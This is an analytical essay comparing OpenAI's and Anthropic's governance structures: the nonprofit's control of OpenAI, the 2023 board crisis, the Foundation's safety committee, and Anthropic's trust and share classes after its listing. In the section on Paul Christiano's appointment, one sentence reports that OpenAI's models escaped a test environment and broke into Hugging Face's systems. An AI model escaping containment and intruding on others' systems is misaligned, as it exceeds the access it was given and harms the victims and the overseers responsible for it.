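OpenAI has had three governance structures since 2015. For several months it also planned a fourth, in which its nonprofit would have lost control of the business.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | What the nonprofit can overrule | What investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The board itself | Everything | There are none |
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | Everything | Withhold money, but not vote on directors |
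| Plan of December 2024, never adopted | Stockholders | Nothing, beyond its vote as a minority owner | Elect and remove directors |
| Public benefit corporation, since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | Safety decisions and a list of major changes | Remove some directors by a two-thirds vote |

OpenAI gave the same reason for each change it proposed after 2015, which was that it needed more money.

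### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a charity with no owners. Its board filled its own vacancies, so no outsider could replace a director. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's legal purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity and not to advance "the private gain of any person". The founders hoped to raise $1 billion in donations, but OpenAI says it received about $130 million.

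In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell investors a limited claim on its profits. The nonprofit managed this company directly, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make money. In the agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

A profit cap limited how much OpenAI's investors could receive. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes a cap of 100 times the original investment for the earliest investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later investors to have lower caps, but it never published the full terms. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times into about 620 times after ten years.

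A cap this high makes no difference to an ordinary successful company. It was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and earned more than any company before it. Most of that money would then have gone to a charity.

### Why the board lost in 2023

OpenAI's six-member board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four members voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They had the legal power to do it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and no investor could vote a director out.

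The staff could leave together, and within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Employees also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares if the company collapsed.

Microsoft made the threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group there, and the staff letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and ran the computers OpenAI used. Nadella said soon afterwards that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

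Other investors had less leverage. Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit, but they would probably have struggled to win because they had signed an agreement that put the mission first. Their refusal to invest more was a bigger danger to the company than a lawsuit.

In the bargaining formula used earlier, each side gets what it could have had alone plus half of the joint gain from agreeing. If, to use invented numbers, OpenAI with its staff was worth 100, the board without the staff had almost nothing, and Microsoft with the staff had perhaps 60, then the board could expect only about 20 from a deal. A board can therefore have the right to make every decision and still have very little bargaining power.

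The directors also weakened their own position. As Stokel-Walker recounts, they said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff few details and named two interim chief executives in three days. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders. A board that had a successor ready and published its evidence might have kept some of the staff, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer.

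People disagree about why the directors acted. WilmerHale concluded that they acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review. Sutskever's testimony fits that finding. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described writing a 52-page memo for the three outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

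Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it. Toner's public account gives this some support, since she complains that Altman misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Concern for safety and distrust of Altman are compatible explanations, because directors learn most of what they know about safety from the chief executive and cannot oversee it if they cannot trust those reports. But nobody asked the staff to choose between stopping a dangerous release and protecting the value of their shares, so we cannot infer from the affair how they would have chosen.

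Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble". The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and all but one of the original directors then left the board. The first members of the new board were D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* dates the restructuring effort from Altman's removal and return. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". Under the plan, the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas like health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's proposed stake, reportedly worth $30 billion, at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

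Charity law made OpenAI's restructuring difficult. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Both could go to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because part of its next funding round depended on restructuring by the end of 2025.

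Musk added to the pressure in February 2025 by leading a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Managers can therefore favour nonprofit control for their own reasons. *Not For Private Gain* points out that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, their power to appoint the company's board would mainly protect managers from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

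On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

The argument then moved to what nonprofit control meant. In a letter of 12 May, Not For Private Gain objected that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against other interests, whereas directors of the capped-profit company had to put it first. Unless the new company's charter restored that duty, the nonprofit would be appointing people who were free to put other interests ahead of its mission. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

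### What the attorneys general obtained

The final agreements of October 2025 restored the directors' duty to the mission only for safety and security issues. On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On all other issues, they balance the two.

The Foundation's general power comes from a special class of shares called Class N, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's stock of the same name. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the holder of these shares alone appoints the company's directors and may also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

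- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors
- amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This is a large change from the committee OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024, which included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board.

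The states also get regular access to the people in charge. Senior company executives must be available to California's lawyers every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights. It also pays for any experts the state hires to review the change.

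These controls have gaps. Nobody outside OpenAI has a clear definition of "safety and security". The committee's approval right is in a contract between the Foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. California would presumably get notice first and could sue, but the agreement does not give the state a veto.

OpenAI also agreed that the company would follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise could cost investors a great deal of money. The directors would have to ignore that loss if they treated the choice as a safety decision but weigh it if they treated it as a commercial one, so whoever classifies the decision may determine the outcome.

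Investors gained one power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so removing a director against its wishes would have taken about 90% of the remaining shares, which was impossible without Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation would then have filled the empty seats.

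This is much weaker than a failsafe that lets investors remove the guardians. But a director who expects to lose such a vote may still become more cautious, and the Foundation's opponents can win more easily as its stake shrinks. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need 78% of the other shares.

### A larger stake and no cap

The restructuring abolished the profit caps. OpenAI says everyone now holds the same type of traditional stock, which grows in value with the company. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Its stake in the old company was reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps.

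Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the old caps would have taken full effect once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total. This figure is invented because the real terms are private. The table also leaves out shares issued later.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
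| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit up to about $1.3 trillion and worse above that. Caps that rose every year would have moved this threshold higher. The nonprofit therefore gained if OpenAI has ordinary commercial success but lost if it achieves AGI, the outcome the cap was meant for. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cited by Transformer, argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the shares as fair compensation for what it gave up.

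OpenAI gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, to help replace the upside it lost. The Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost upside the warrant replaces. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. This concern is stronger if the Foundation can collect as soon as the price is high enough than if the price only counts at the end of the 15 years.

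New shares have probably already diluted the Foundation's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if all of that money bought new stock. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a lower figure from *The New York Times*. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes with the Class N shares rather than its ordinary stake.

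### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, so when they oversee the company, they are largely overseeing themselves.

Many of OpenAI's directors also have business reasons to want the company to do well. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, and both their companies buy from OpenAI. Ties like these are common on corporate boards and don't prove that anyone has acted badly, but they are harder to defend when a director's job is to put a charity's mission ahead of sales.

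The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take an annual course on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the course. The company's board also decides which of its members count as independent.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee and is not allowed to sit on the company's board. He can attend all board meetings and receives the information that directors regularly get, but he does not have a director's duty to stockholders.

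The agreements required that, within a year, another director serve only on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the deal, notes that Paul Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The appointment also came soon after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and the report card treats the timing as public relations. California's wording called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on that board, which suggests that an existing member would give up a company seat. Delaware's wording required only that two Foundation directors have no company seat. OpenAI met the Delaware version by adding a new person, which left all nine directors who sat on both boards in place.

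Christiano is still a serious choice. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and has tested frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This removes one conflict of interest but also takes an expert away from the government's testing.

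Kolter and Christiano are two of the Foundation board's eleven directors, so they cannot win a vote of the full board on their own. They have better odds on the safety committee, whose other members in September 2024 were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. If all three still serve and nobody else has joined, Kolter and Christiano need only one more vote to halt a release.

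### Whether control became stronger or weaker

OpenAI argues that the restructuring strengthened the nonprofit. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) says that the nonprofit keeps its authority and now also shares directly in the company's success. After the deal closed, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives" and called the structure the strongest of its kind in the industry. OpenAI could add that the safety committee's power is now in writing and that two states are monitoring the arrangement.

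Critics note that the nonprofit managed the whole business under the 2019 structure and now manages none of it. It has also lost the profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI itself, which it had because Microsoft's licence stopped short of AGI. Its remaining control over AGI comes from its safety powers and its power over directors. Not For Private Gain concludes that the outcome conflicts with the charitable mission but substantially improves on the December 2024 plan. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

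Much of this disagreement is about what the settlement should be compared with. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, which is true and does not contradict the critics. The better argument for OpenAI is that the control the nonprofit gave up had not worked. In 2023 the nonprofit had authority over everything but could not enforce its most important decision, so a narrow power that the committee can use may be worth more.

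There is some evidence that the nonprofit can use its control. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance, which also weakens Weissman's claim. But Taylor, the Foundation's chair, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was "a grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. If its chair sees it mainly as a grantmaking charity, the Foundation may find it hard to exercise control over the company in a dispute.

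### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but said it might wait to list because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman also gave 2027 as the date (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

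By December, OpenAI planned to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. This left OpenAI with less freedom to refuse investors' terms than Anthropic had in November.

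The California agreement does not end the Foundation's rights when the company goes public. The Foundation keeps them as long as it holds the Class N shares, and neither side can terminate the agreement alone. The Foundation would have to consent to losing its power over directors, and give the state 21 days' notice before doing so. Anthropic's public investors accepted a similar lack of say over that company's board.

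The safety committee's rights are less protected. OpenAI must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but it only has to send material amendments to the contract containing the committee's approval right "promptly", which could mean after they are made. The contract is between the Foundation and the company, so nine people sit on both sides of any renegotiation. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

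A listing could also let investors and the public see what the committee can block. The prospectus would have to describe who controls the company, and the contract might have to be filed as an exhibit.

### How durable the control has been

The nonprofit has more formal power than the December 2024 plan would have left it, but its powers are much narrower than they were. It kept the right to appoint directors through a boardroom crisis, a hostile bid and a deadline from OpenAI's investors. The attorneys general deserve much of the credit, since OpenAI's leaders had proposed giving up that right.

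Practical ability is the weakest part of the Foundation's control. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss Altman today, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four votes from directors who also sit on the company's board. Staff could still threaten to leave, and they have more to lose now that they own shares with no cap on their value. Microsoft's licence now covers models made after AGI, which would help it carry on without OpenAI. But Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, so a future board could turn to other suppliers. On balance, a second dismissal would probably be no easier to sustain than the one in 2023.

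Halting a release is a smaller step because it doesn't force staff to choose between two leaders or immediately threaten the company's survival. The committee's two requests are a good sign for delays of this kind. They are little evidence about a year-long halt, which would cost the company far more and might start another revolt.

The committee can review how OpenAI develops its models, but the agreements describe only a power to halt releases, not training or internal use. That power is less suited to dangers that arise before a release. Other decisions about transformative AI, such as who can buy it and how its profits are shared, may not count as safety decisions. If they don't, the Foundation can influence them only by choosing the directors.

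## The trust and the founders' share at Anthropic

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and do not sit on its board, so they are further from the business than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. But they elect only four of Anthropic's seven directors, whereas the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trustees have also shared power with the company's seven co-founders, whose single special share lets them outvote all other stockholders on general matters.

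### The 2023 design

Anthropic created the trust's stock, Class T, when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. As Morley and colleagues describe, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each increase came after a set time or a fundraising milestone. Even if fundraising went slowly, the trust was due to elect a majority of the board within four years.

Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on who serves next. Short terms let them replace a colleague who has lost interest or acquired a conflict, without having to prove misconduct. But a trustee who takes an unpopular position soon needs the other trustees' votes to stay. By comparison, a governor of the US Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, partly so that nobody can use reappointment to influence decisions.

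### Who the trustees and directors are

Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, of the five trustees Anthropic chose in 2023, was still serving in October 2026. Losing four of five trustees in about three years works out to about 40% a year, far more than the 15% in the earlier example of drift. Newer trustees have left too. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October.

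| Trustee in October 2026 | Background | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist who advises the government on national security | 2026 |
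| Fifth seat | Vacant | |

The trustees were slow to fill their seats on the company's board. Their first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined in May 2024, about a year after Anthropic created the Class T stock. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in early 2026. In April, Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. That gave the trust four of the seven directors, a year ahead of the deadline. Kreps resigned about five weeks later, and his seat was still empty in early October.

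Before the listing, according to loops, common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture investor. The founders' share now decides elections for all three seats.

### The failsafe

Anthropic's lawyers disclosed the failsafe in 2023, but not how large a supermajority of stockholders it required. The reported threshold is 85% of stockholders' voting power, so anyone with just over 15% could protect the trust by withholding their votes.

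The founders may have had enough votes to do this themselves, or nearly enough. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 9% of the company after the listing and hold a larger share of the votes, because Amazon's and Google's shares carry none. Outside investors would therefore have found it hard to abolish the trust if all the founders opposed it. But the founders could have joined those investors, and the trustees could not have stopped them.

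Outsiders could not check any of this because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Drafters acting in good faith could still leave the trust powerless by mistake, because a trust that must act against people with enormous financial incentives is hard to design.

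In October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's public charter for a way to override the trustees and found none. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a private voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined, and loops thought this might restrict which directors the trust could choose.

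Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported on 22 October that the trust's terms were still undisclosed, although Anthropic was already meeting potential investors. Rijo reports that four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders with its prospectus. Criticism during a three-year dispute over secrecy had not persuaded Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, but it did so when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

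Mowshowitz notes that the founders can still overrule the trust with the employees' support, even after the listing. It is less certain whether stockholders can still change the trust by an 85% vote. If they can, and if the founders' share counts towards the total, the founders would bring 50.1% and need another 34.9%, about 70% of everyone else's votes. The other stockholders together have at most 49.9%, so they could not reach the threshold without the founders.

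### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June and published a version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
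| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". Someone who buys 1% of the Class A shares gets about 0.5% of the general vote, and the founders can outvote all Class A holders combined.

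Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic moved 846.8 million Class N shares, a class its strategic partners also hold, to a Public Benefit Fund. These shares were roughly 5% of the company's stock and were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. According to Bilanz, the fund could donate to charities or support the company's mission in other ways. Because Class N shares carry no ordinary vote, Anthropic could set aside this much money for the public without giving anyone more control.

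The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The trust used to hold 1,000 shares, which Anthropic merged into one in September without changing the trust's powers. Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Adding seats for other directors is a common way to weaken a guardian, but under this wording it would require adding seats for the trust too.

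Class F gives the founders 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues and however few the founders own. At Meta or Alphabet, a founder who sells ten-vote shares normally loses the extra votes. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which on current figures would leave the seven together with just under 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. They can therefore give generously without handing control to investors, but they could one day control a company in which they have little money at stake.

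The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a motion, so do 60% of the founders' votes, and it passes. A deadlock among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which public shareholders can decide a vote.

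Class E gives employees a formal vote on a few matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. Employees can also be asked to settle certain disputes over the trust's choices, which makes them a third power alongside the founders and the trustees. At OpenAI in 2023, staff could overturn the board's decision only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can express some of the same opposition by voting, which is less destructive. But many of the employees who could overrule the trustees have most of their savings in Anthropic stock, which the trustees are barred from owning so that money does not affect their judgement.

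The listing also changed how Anthropic chooses its other directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The independent trust's power therefore let an executive help choose candidates for the board that supervises executives, although the trustees still make the final choice for the board seats they fill.

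### Removing a director without cause

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in one of their four directors, who has done nothing wrong but always sides with management.

1. The trustees decide among themselves. With one of their five seats vacant, they could split two against two.
2. If they agree, the trust uses its Class T share to remove the director. The prospectus gives it a general power to "elect and remove" these directors. Delaware's default rule also helps, because only the class of stock that elected a director votes on removing that director without cause.
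3. The founders may object and seek the employees' support. If this is one of the disputes that employees can settle, the founders and employees could defeat the trust.
4. If the removal stands, the trustees choose a successor.

It is unclear whether the founders can challenge the removal of one of these directors without cause. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic writes only that the trust "generally" has authority over these directors and that employees vote on "certain limited matters". An employee vote would also take time, so it matters a great deal whether the director keeps the seat until the vote is over.

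The trustees would be wise to choose a successor before they remove a director. An empty seat would split the board three to three, as it did after Kreps resigned. If the listed company kept the old rule that the chief executive breaks ties, the trust would lose its majority until it filled the seat.

The trust cannot remove the other three directors, including Dario Amodei, because that normally takes a vote of the founders' share. The trust's directors could still dismiss him as chief executive, because the board fills that position by majority vote.

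### A disagreement over a release

The trust would face a harder case if the founders wanted to release a powerful new model that the trustees thought was too dangerous.

The decision starts with management, where the founders hold the top two jobs. Anthropic's safety framework sets out the tests and safeguards, but the trust does not approve the result. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company, ask for information and choose directors.

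The trust's right to advance notice may not help either. It applies before Anthropic transfers a capable model, and an ordinary release may not count as a transfer, because customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy. The trustees could then first learn of the launch from their directors or from the news.

If the directors vote on the release, the four Class T directors can stop it even if the other three want it. But Delaware law requires them to use their own judgement rather than follow the trustees' instructions, and to act for the company and its stockholders. At a public benefit corporation, they must also weigh the public benefit. If one of the four studied the test results, honestly concluded that the model was safe enough and voted with the founders, the release would go ahead by four votes to three.

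The trustees' last resort is to replace that director, which would involve all the difficulties of the previous case. The replacement could take weeks, and Anthropic might release the model in days. The board could delay the release, but only if a majority of its members wanted to.

The founders' main advantage in this dispute is that they run the company. Their 50.1% has no direct effect, because stockholders do not vote on product releases. It would matter later if the founders asked employees to help them overrule the trust's choice of a new director.

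The positions are less equal if the trustees favour a release and the founders want to wait. A chief executive can delay a launch by ordering more tests. To overrule the delay, the trust would need four directors willing to order the release or replace the chief executive. Anthropic's structure therefore gives cautious founders more power than cautious trustees.

In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both trust-elected directors. KSL does not report that the trust can block a release through them. If the committee could only advise, its two members would have to persuade two more directors to block one.

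### Several founders leave

The founders' share disappears only when the number of founders in Founder LLC, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days, so it can survive four of them leaving.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the share |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | The share ends after 90 days |

The founders' share would keep 50.1% of the vote even if four of the seven founders left, and two of the remaining three could then decide how to cast it. If those two were Dario and Daniela Amodei, one family would decide every general stockholder vote. This is a realistic possibility, since the founders are wealthy enough to retire and all seven once left OpenAI.

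The count depends on membership of Founder LLC, so the terms of the founders' agreement matter. A founder who stopped working at Anthropic but stayed in the LLC could in principle keep a say in control of the company. A rule that forced departing founders out of the LLC would end the founders' control sooner.

Once the Class F share ends, Class A holders elect the directors the trust does not choose. KSL reports that the board then divides into three groups of similar size, whose members serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would need several elections to replace the directors Class A holders elect, and the trust would still elect a majority. Delaware's default rules would also make a quick takeover harder, because they let stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause.

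Dario Amodei might keep some influence even without the founders' share. Rijo reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. As the founders give away their equity, charities that receive it without such a condition could become an independent voting bloc.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees would then have more power than ever, and the people best able to overrule them would be gone. The trustees would also choose their own successors. Discussing OpenAI, the law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that a lasting structure has to allow for successors "who are not as congenial", and this applies to trustees as much as to executives.

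Anthropic has also prepared for the loss of the trust. If someone with no duty to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. These provisions would let a director favour safety over profit, but the new holder could choose directors who did not want to.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They understand the technology, have worked together for years and chose to bind the company to a public purpose before anyone required it. If they had listed the company with one vote per share, index funds and other large investors would have elected three directors. Anthropic says its arrangements for the period after the founders are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

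Anthropic warns investors that profit is not its only aim. Its directors must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI. This legally allows them to accept lower returns for the sake of safety, but does not require them to put safety first. OpenAI's agreements do require that of its directors on safety and security issues.

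A shareholder who bought after reading Anthropic's warnings that it might forgo profit will find it hard to claim later that the company misled investors. Clearer warnings can therefore make directors feel safer voting for an expensive delay.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus could have been much clearer, and that it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would support slowing the development of the most capable models only if the whole industry did so. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. An investor could reasonably take this to mean that the company will balance safety against returns but will not stop racing its rivals.

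The trustees can now also address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary by the trust. The company publishes the report and sets its framework, so this is weaker than a right to publish independently. But a blunt commentary from unhappy trustees would attract attention, and readers would easily notice if a later report had no commentary.

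### Objections to the trustees

One objection is that the founders helped choose the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors chose everyone since. The founders can benefit from this without controlling any trustee, as long as the first trustees broadly share their outlook and pick others like themselves. The company's right to be consulted about new trustees adds to the founders' influence.

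Heavy turnover has weakened the company's direct connection to the trustees, since Shah is the only one it picked alone. Bernanke and Fontaine built their reputations in long careers before Anthropic existed. But even trustees with no financial or personal ties to the founders may come to share their view of AI, especially if they learn most of what they know about it from the company.

Critics also point out that few of the trustees know much about AI safety, although Anthropic listed it first among the fields the trust was meant to cover. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, the obvious AI safety specialist among the first trustees, has left. The four trustees in office in October were best known for their work in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics.

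Generalists can be good trustees because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they can judge character and experience without being able to read a model's test results. Anthropic emphasises that Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. There he had to make unpopular decisions quickly, with incomplete information, at an institution designed to resist political pressure. Stubbs is a scientist used to assessing technical evidence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment just as the planned listing was about to put the structure under more pressure.

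This defence would be more convincing if the trustees had chosen specialists as directors. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run large organisations, and Narasimhan has overseen more than 35 new medicines in an industry where companies must prove a product safe before selling it. But none of them is an AI safety researcher, while several of the founders are, including Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah. In a technical dispute, the founders' side would therefore have the strongest claim to expertise, and the directors meant to check them would have to find experts elsewhere. The vacancies in October gave the trustees a chance to appoint specialists.

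### How the balance of power changed

| | 2023 design | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats on the board | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Elected by common and preferred stockholders | Controlled by the founders' share |
| Known way to overrule the trust | A large supermajority of stockholders | The founders and employees together |
| Employees' formal role | None as a group | Votes on certain limited matters |
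| Trust agreement | Private | Filed with the prospectus |

The trust has more board seats than in 2023 and a firmer claim to a majority. Outsiders can find out much more about its powers. But it has gained no direct power over the decisions that worry its supporters most, such as training or releasing a dangerous model.

The founders gained the most. Before the listing, their influence came from their jobs, their shares and the staff's trust. They now also have a majority of general votes, which they cannot lose by selling stock or raising money. Venture investors lost the board seat that preferred stockholders used to fill, and public investors have little say unless the founders deadlock or leave.

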